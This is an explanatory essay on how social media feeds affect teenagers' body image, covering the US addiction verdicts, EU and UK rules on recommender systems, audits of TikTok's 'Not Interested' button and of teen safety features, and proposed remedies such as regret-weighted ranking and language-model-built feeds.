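In *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University. Nesi thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop using social media even though it seriously impairs their lives, but is the wrong word for the vast majority of users. Psychologists have no agreed criteria for diagnosing social media addiction.

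The Wall Street Journal's editorial board, which Calvert quotes, raised a different objection. K.G.M. had experienced domestic abuse early in her childhood, and such experiences can leave a person more prone to mental illness. The board added that most children who use social media don't have severe problems.

Neither objection shows that the jury was wrong. K.G.M. could be one of the few people Nesi has in mind, and Nesi believes that using the word "addiction" sparingly strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable. The jurors didn't need to decide whether social media addiction is an illness, because none of their seven questions mentions it. An abusive childhood doesn't defeat a claim either, because the law protects people who are more fragile than average, and abuse and Instagram could both have been substantial factors.

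The critics have a stronger case about the evidence on design. The jurors had to separate the effects of endless scrolling and autoplay from the effects of the posts, and none of the experiments described so far changed either feature on its own. Kuhl agreed with Google that the causation issues were "undeniably complex" and left them to the jury. Jurors hear weeks of detail about one person's life that no survey collects, but those details can't show how K.G.M. would have fared without autoplay.

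### Is the design of a feed speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including editors' choices about what to publish. Meta argued that K.G.M.'s claims targeted its choices about how to organise and present other people's speech. The columnist David French, whom Calvert quotes, similarly argued that a social media site delivers speech, whereas alcohol and cigarettes deliver a drug. Erwin Chemerinsky, a constitutional scholar, objected that all media try to hold people's attention, as television series and novels do with cliffhangers.

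Kuhl replied that endless scrolling affects how people use a platform no matter which posts they see, so it isn't comparable to an editor choosing what to include. Meta also argued that the scrolling had merely led K.G.M. to watch content. Kuhl answered that courts have repeatedly refused to give companies immunity just because the harm wouldn't have happened without someone else's content.

Kuhl's distinction works fairly well for autoplay, which will start a cookery video as readily as a dieting video, but badly for ranking. Deciding which posts a girl sees is much more like editing, and the harm that the engagement argument predicts comes from particular kinds of post. Courts that follow her approach would therefore never rule on the claim that a recommender system harms people by selecting dieting or physique videos for them.

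Critics also say that the settlement gave the states changes that judges would have struck down as unconstitutional if a law or court order had required them. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Jackson that the constitutional questions are largely closed because both sides consented. She doubts that even users whose access is restricted could challenge the settlement. She also fears that age checks will require Meta to collect more data about everyone, and that limits on sexual content could lead to censorship of LGBTQ topics.

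Haley Hinkle of Fairplay draws the opposite lesson, telling Bansal and Hendrix that by asking a court to approve the changes, Meta had admitted that law enforcers can regulate its design. Her claim goes too far, because a company can agree to changes that no court could impose. Several states have passed laws requiring similar changes, and legal challenges to those laws have had mixed results so far.

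### European rules on ranking

European law also protects speech, and it generally shields platforms from liability for illegal posts they don't know about. But it allows regulators to set rules for how platforms rank posts. Regulators don't have to prove that a feed made a particular child ill, because the companies have a duty to assess and reduce risks.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to consider how their recommender systems could affect minors and people's mental wellbeing. They must also offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated predictions based on a user's personal data. This option is broader than the one in Meta's American settlement, which covers only teenagers and the home feed.

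The European Commission, which enforces these rules on the largest platforms, published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025. It advises platforms to turn off autoplay by default and to give more weight to explicit signals from children than to implicit ones. For example, a platform would give less weight to how long a girl lingered on a dieting video and more to whether she pressed "Not Interested". The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms meet their obligations.

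In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the Digital Services Act. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender system, and said that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how these could harm users' wellbeing. TikTok rejected the finding. A company can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, and can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if that decision confirms the breach.

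In the UK, a bill to regulate online platforms was already before Parliament when Walker made his recommendations. It became the Online Safety Act in 2023, and its main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. Its codes of practice set out what platforms with risky recommender systems should do for children:

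- Keep posts that are likely to promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of their feeds.
- Remove certain other harmful posts from their feeds or make them much less prominent, including posts that shame people for their bodies or promote hopelessness.
- Let children say that they don't want to see a recommended post.

Companies can choose other measures if these protect children as well.

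The British categories would cover much of the material Molly Russell saw. They wouldn't cover an ordinary workout video that shows a lean body without shaming anyone, or a sensible video about giving up sugar. The EU's duty to reduce risks is broad enough to cover a feed that shows a vulnerable teenager hundreds of such videos, but the Commission would have to decide how many are too many.

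## Which changes to feeds reduce the harm?

European and British laws require platforms to make their feeds safer for children, but it isn't yet clear which changes would do that. A remedy should be tested for whether it changes what people see and whether it changes how they feel, but researchers have mostly tested the first. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which a new ranking or setting improved users' body image, so for most remedies the evidence on feelings is indirect.

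### Telling TikTok to stop

The mildest remedy is to let users decide what they see. To test whether people can remove a topic from their TikTok feeds, Kaplan and colleagues compared artificial accounts that started with identical viewing histories, so any later difference between the feeds came from what the accounts did next or from chance.

To signal an interest in fitness, an account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those about fitness and skipping the others. Fitness videos made up 38% of those 200 videos, compared with 1.5% of the feed of an account that skipped every video.

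The researchers first tested the controls on cooking videos. Some accounts kept watching them, some skipped them, and some watched them and then pressed "Not Interested". Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used the button. The share for accounts that used the button was statistically indistinguishable from that in an unpersonalised feed. With cooking at 4.75% of 200 videos, each of these accounts pressed the button only about ten times.

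The button worked even though the accounts had watched the videos first. That could help people who feel drawn to videos that upset them, like the interviewees who described a "morbid curiosity", because they could watch one and still reject the next.

Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 longer experiments on three topics. The button reduced a topic more than skipping did in ten of them, and made no clear difference in the other five. Afterwards, some accounts went back to watching the topic. The researchers counted a relapse if such an account received significantly more videos on it than an account that kept rejecting them:

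| Topic | Share of feed after showing interest | Share without interest | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

With only five runs, the difference for fitness could easily be due to chance. Across all three topics, feeds relapsed in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after "Not Interested", which is better evidence that the button has a longer-lasting effect.

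A feed may be right to bring back a topic that a user had given up. Someone who stops watching cookery videos in January and watches them again in March probably wants them back. But someone recovering from an eating disorder may linger on dieting videos on one bad evening, and a system that relies on viewing has trouble telling these cases apart. A better control for that person would block a topic until they chose to unblock it, whatever they watched in the meantime. TikTok's keyword filters might come close to this, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't test them, and creators can leave out or disguise the relevant words.

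Real users may also get less from the button than these accounts did. TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press, and few people would use it as persistently as software does. Some users report that it doesn't work at all. Kaplan and colleagues think these reports are compatible with their results, because a measurable fall can still be smaller than people expect.

The "Not Interested" button may work less well on Instagram. For Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), testers used it on a series of videos of graphic injuries and then received more videos of people breaking bones. The test was informal and had no matching account for comparison, so a partial reduction would have been hard to notice.

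Griffiths and colleagues warned clinicians that patients who only stop liking harmful videos probably won't change their feeds. The TikTok audit suggests that clinicians could more usefully advise patients to press "Not Interested" on every harmful video and expect to have to keep doing it. We don't know whether this would make patients feel better, because the audit used artificial accounts.

### Starting again

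A reset discards what a system has inferred about a user's interests. Fairplay expects the benefit to be temporary, although its testers didn't follow a reset account long enough to find out. Kaplan and colleagues' results support that expectation. If a reset account behaves much like a new one, a person who returns to the same searches could have a feed full of fitness content again within 200 videos. A reset should help most when someone's interests have already changed but their feed still reflects the old ones.

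A newest-first feed removes all recommendations. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that American teenagers can choose Home and Reels feeds that contain only posts from accounts they follow. Parents who supervise an account can make this the default, but the teenager can still open the recommended feed.

People use feeds less when posts appear mostly newest first. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which such a feed reduced time spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10%. Mosseri more recently estimated that engagement can fall by as much as 50%. One possible reason for the larger drop is that recommended videos now take up far more of people's time on Instagram, so removing them reduces use more.

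Switching off the feed's ranking had no measurable effect on the wellbeing of adults on X. It is more promising for people who have just joined, or who first unfollow the accounts that make them feel worse.

### Protecting teenagers by default

A setting that is off by default helps only the users who look for it. Meta automatically puts teenagers into Teen Accounts, which limit who can contact them and what they see. Under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen these protections, according to Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024). Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025) describes a later change, under which teenagers should by default see roughly what they might see in an age-appropriate film, and parents can choose a stricter setting.

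Film ratings are a better model for handling violence and swearing than for handling dieting content. A single workout scene is no reason to restrict a film, but the concern about feeds is the effect of seeing a hundred or more workout posts.

Fairplay tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers between March and July 2025, before Meta adopted the film standard. It rated eight as fully working, nine as limited and 30 as ineffective or no longer available. Those 30 included all eight tools for sensitive content, and test accounts still received body-related posts that Fairplay thought were likely to harm teenagers.

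Under Fairplay's strict grading, a tool failed if a tester could get around it in less than three minutes, and one that reduced harm without preventing it could get only the middle grade. A filter that is easy to get around might still protect a child who never tries, but it would do less for a teenager with an eating disorder who is determined to find dieting posts. Fairplay also didn't measure how often teenagers see such posts.

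A team led by Northeastern University computer scientist Laura Edelson tested 86 child safety features on four social media platforms in 2026. A feature passed if it worked as the company described and a child could realistically find and use it. Only 35 passed, according to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*. Another 34 were broken, eight worked but were too hard to reach, and the testers couldn't trigger the other nine. Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* gives failure rates of 73% for Snapchat, 66% for Instagram, 55% for YouTube and 50% for TikTok.

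Meta called the audit "fundamentally flawed" and said that teenagers with Teen Accounts see less sensitive content and spend less time on Instagram at night. Its objection has some merit on the missing features, since a warning screen appears only when something in the feed requires one. Arturo Béjar, who co-wrote the audit, is also a former Meta engineering director who testified at the states' trial of the company. But Reuters repeated some of Fairplay's earlier tests on Instagram and got the same results, according to Daily Sabah.

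Both audits mostly tested whether features work, not whether they change a feed. Two other teams compared the feeds of artificial accounts with different ages. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) report preliminary results that TikTok showed almost the same amount of harmful content to accounts registered to young people and to adults.

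*Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 videos that TikTok, YouTube and Instagram recommended to accounts with a stated age of 13 or 18. When the accounts only scrolled on YouTube, 15% of the videos recommended to the younger accounts were harmful, compared with 8% for the older accounts. On all three platforms, the younger accounts reached their first harmful video sooner than the older ones, within three to five minutes.

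The two comparisons are reasonable evidence that a stated age of 13 did not filter these feeds strongly, but it is too early to conclude that a teenager is safer pretending to be 18. Eltaher and colleagues ran only two accounts for each combination of age, platform and behaviour, so one unusual feed could have a large effect on the results. Most of the harm they found was mild, and the most common categories were mature themes and hate speech rather than bodies or diets. In the podcast episode *Do Social Media Child Safety and Content Moderation Features Work?*, Edelson still advises that children's accounts use their real age.

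The companies' own evidence mostly concerns parents. In a survey Meta commissioned, 94% of American parents called Teen Accounts helpful, according to Instagram's *updates to teen accounts*. YouTube told reporters that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts agreed the tools gave them confidence. Neither figure measures what teenagers see or how they feel.

### Blocked searches and repeated themes

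All four platforms in Edelson's audit say they block dangerous searches and direct children to support. YouTube's restriction on search results passed the audit, although a child could dismiss its page of support resources and carry on. Instagram suggested deliberately misspelled alternatives when someone using a child's account began typing a search about eating disorders. After a similar search, TikTok suggested phrases from communities that promote anorexia. Blocking particular words can therefore fail because the platform's search suggestions supply others.

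Limits on repeated themes would address the concern about feeds more directly, because they would restrict how many workout videos a person sees without banning them. TikTok says it already reduces repetition, but fitness content reached 38% of the feed in Kaplan and colleagues' test, so its rules evidently still allow a lot of repetition.

A stricter limit would still depend on software recognising the theme. Suppose a platform limits fitness to one video in five, but its software recognises only 60% of fitness videos. If fitness makes up 38% of a feed, the software would detect only 23% and remove enough to reduce that to 20%. The true share would fall only to about 35%.

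In one group's tests, the share of YouTube's recommendations that were openly harmful fell by two thirds between 2024 and 2026, which suggests that a platform can recommend fewer such videos. Videos that are harmful only when someone sees many of them are harder to deal with. The videos that replace harmful ones don't have to be about bodies. In Kilby and Mickelson's experiment, travel videos reduced body dissatisfaction about as much as body-positive ones did.

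### Hidden likes and time limits

Some remedies change the app's interface but not how it ranks posts. Instagram tested hiding like counts in a project called Daisy, which Adam Mosseri said would create "a less pressurized environment". Wells and colleagues reported in the Wall Street Journal that the trial showed no change in overall wellbeing. Instagram still introduced an option to hide like counts in May 2021.

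The result is less surprising given that girls saw the same bodies in their feeds whether or not posts showed a like count. A general measure of wellbeing could also miss an effect limited to body image or to anxiety about posting.

Few teenagers are likely to have used the option to hide likes much. Fairplay found that they had to hide likes on each of their own posts after publishing it, and couldn't make this the default. Meta's settlement with the states requires it to hide likes by default for teenagers, which could provide a better test if researchers get access to the data.

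The evidence for time limits is better, at least when people keep to them. In the trial by Thai and colleagues, distressed students who cut their social media use to about an hour a day felt better about their appearance and weight. But some apps let people ignore their limits. Only one in three tools meant to curb compulsive use passed Edelson's audit, and users could "snooze" the break reminders on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. Meta and YouTube replied that teenagers can't dismiss the limits their parents set.

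Softer measures can also reduce use. El Malki and colleagues describe MyTime, an app that let people schedule less time for apps they considered a poor use of their time. Time on those apps fell by 21%, while time on the useful ones stayed the same.

Time limits don't change the mix of posts in a feed. In ABC News' *Meta's new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026), Béjar compares Meta's new two-hour limit to rationing a teenager's alcohol or cigarettes. A rough calculation supports part of his point. In Meta's study, "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what vulnerable teenagers saw and 3.3% of what the others saw. If a vulnerable teenager uses Instagram for three hours a day, a two-hour limit would remove a third of those posts. Reducing their share to 3.3% would remove more than two thirds, even with no time limit. But a limit may have other benefits,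 such as more sleep.

### Changing what the score rewards

The remedies so far work around a score that mostly rewards engagement. A platform could change the score itself by asking people about posts they have seen, training a model to predict the answers and adding the predictions:

new score = engagement score + a × V − b × R

V is the predicted chance that the user would call the post worth their time. R is the predicted chance that they would regret having watched it, which the platform could learn by asking people the next day. The company chooses the weights a and b. Here is how two videos compare with invented values. The physique video has V = 0.3 and R = 0.4, and the cookery video has V = 0.6 and R = 0.1:

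| Score | Physique video | Cookery video | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 0.60 | 0.50 | Physique |
| Small weight on value (a = 0.2) | 0.66 | 0.62 | Physique |
| Larger weight on value (a = 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.80 | Cookery |
| Penalty for regret (b = 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.45 | Cookery |

In the second row, the company could truthfully say that it now ranks by what users value, even though the order of these two videos wouldn't change.

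Meta already gives some weight to survey answers on Reels, but its surveys ask about users' interest in the videos. El Malki and colleagues note that platforms also ask, "Is this worth your time?" Answers to that question are closer to what people want on reflection, though people can still value videos that make them feel worse.

A penalty for regret targets the conflict in Kleinberg and colleagues' model more directly, because it counts against videos that people watch on impulse and later wish they hadn't. It could fail in at least three ways:

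- People may regret losing an evening without connecting any particular video to how they feel about their bodies.
- Someone with anorexia may not regret a dieting video at all, because the illness makes restriction feel like success.
- People may regret watching something unpleasant but useful, such as a warning about steroids.

No platform appears to have published a test of how such a penalty affects body image. Asking people the next day how they feel about their bodies would address the first problem better than asking about regret, but it would be more intrusive.

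### Letting users write the instructions

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, offer a different approach. A user can describe the feed they want in ordinary words, such as "more climbing, nothing about weight loss". El Malki and colleagues built a system called Bonsai that does this on Bluesky in four steps:

1. A language model turns the user's description into a list of sources and rules about what to include or leave out.
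2. The system collects posts from those sources.
3. A language model scores each post on how well it matches the user's wishes.
4. The system orders the posts by that match, how recent they are and how popular they are, with priorities that the user sets.

The user can inspect and edit the rules, which no ordinary feed allows. The score doesn't have to include past viewing, so an evening of lingering on dieting videos wouldn't change the next day's feed. That would solve the relapse problem in Kaplan and colleagues' audit, as long as the user had asked for the right thing. Giving popularity a high priority could bring back some of the problem, because popular posts are often those that hold attention.

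Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai over several weeks. They found new posts they wanted, filtered out irrelevant or toxic ones and felt more in control. But building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some found it mentally demanding. The research on feeds built from interviews found that many people work out what they want only when asked, so a system that asks good questions might reduce that effort.

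The study did not measure mood or body image, and its 15 participants had chosen to try building a feed. A person's stated wish can also be part of their illness. If someone who is already underweight asks for help getting leaner, a system that follows the request would give them the wrong feed. El Malki and colleagues add that cost, delay and safety problems had kept large platforms from using language models widely in this way.

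Platforms or researchers could instead choose the values themselves. El Malki and colleagues cite an experiment that moved anti-democratic posts down the feed, which reduced hostility between parties without making the feed worse to use. A similar system could move down posts that pressure people to diet. But the rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced hostility without measurably improving wellbeing, so this system might not improve it either.

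### What protection costs

Any filter also removes harmless posts, sometimes more of them than harmful ones. Suppose that 2% of videos promote dangerous dieting, and that a filter catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of other videos. Out of every 1,000 videos, it would remove 16 harmful ones and 49 harmless ones, so about three quarters of the removed videos would be harmless.

Recovery posts are especially likely to be among them, because they use the same words and often the same pictures as posts that promote eating disorders. Instagram once announced that it had blocked a hashtag about recovery as a safety measure. The block made recovery posts harder to find, but when Fairplay typed only part of the hashtag, Instagram suggested alternatives that led to similar eating disorder content.

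Milton and colleagues cite research in which rules meant to protect people with mental illness cut them off from supportive communities, and silenced people from marginalised groups who described their own lives. Most of the tools that participants designed in their workshops instead gave users control, letting them tell the system why they had watched something, limit their own use and state what they wanted to see. A control that users can reverse is less risky than a ban for someone whose main support is online.

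Better protection can also require more personal data. To limit dieting videos only for people at risk of an eating disorder, a platform has to guess who they are, and that guess is sensitive health information even when it is wrong. A user who writes a request such as "I'm recovering from bulimia" discloses that information directly. A limit that applies to everyone avoids this problem, but it also restricts people whom the videos don't harm. Age checks involve a similar trade-off between protection and privacy. Under the settlement, Meta will check the ages of a child's friends after removing that child for being under 13.

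LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) describes research that found Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat had moved away from protective defaults towards tools such as parental controls. Unlike defaults, these tools depend on a parent having the time and knowledge to use them. The information they provide can also be misleading. When Fairplay's testers linked a parent's account to a teenager's, the parent saw no sign that Instagram was recommending violent or self-harm posts.

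Teenagers have trouble with the settings too. In *Available but Not Usable*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) watched 11 teenagers attempt six privacy and safety tasks on four platforms. They concluded that protective settings may be too hard to use, or may not last. Even limiting Instagram notifications to messages from friends meant going through 50 switches on ten screens, according to Fairplay.

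Edelson's main lesson from her audit is that "making the default experience the safest one" works very well. Instagram's private accounts for teenagers passed the audit because teenagers didn't have to find a setting. A default limit on repeated dieting videos would have the same advantage, though its effect on body image would still need testing.

Age-based defaults leave adults out. Engadget's *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* (2026) notes that Instagram's new option to turn off recommendations is only for teenagers in the United States. Adults can adopt some of Meta's other protections one at a time, but not the whole set. Griffiths and colleagues analysed the TikTok feeds of patients aged 16 to 38, so a protection that ended at 18 would not cover the adults among them.
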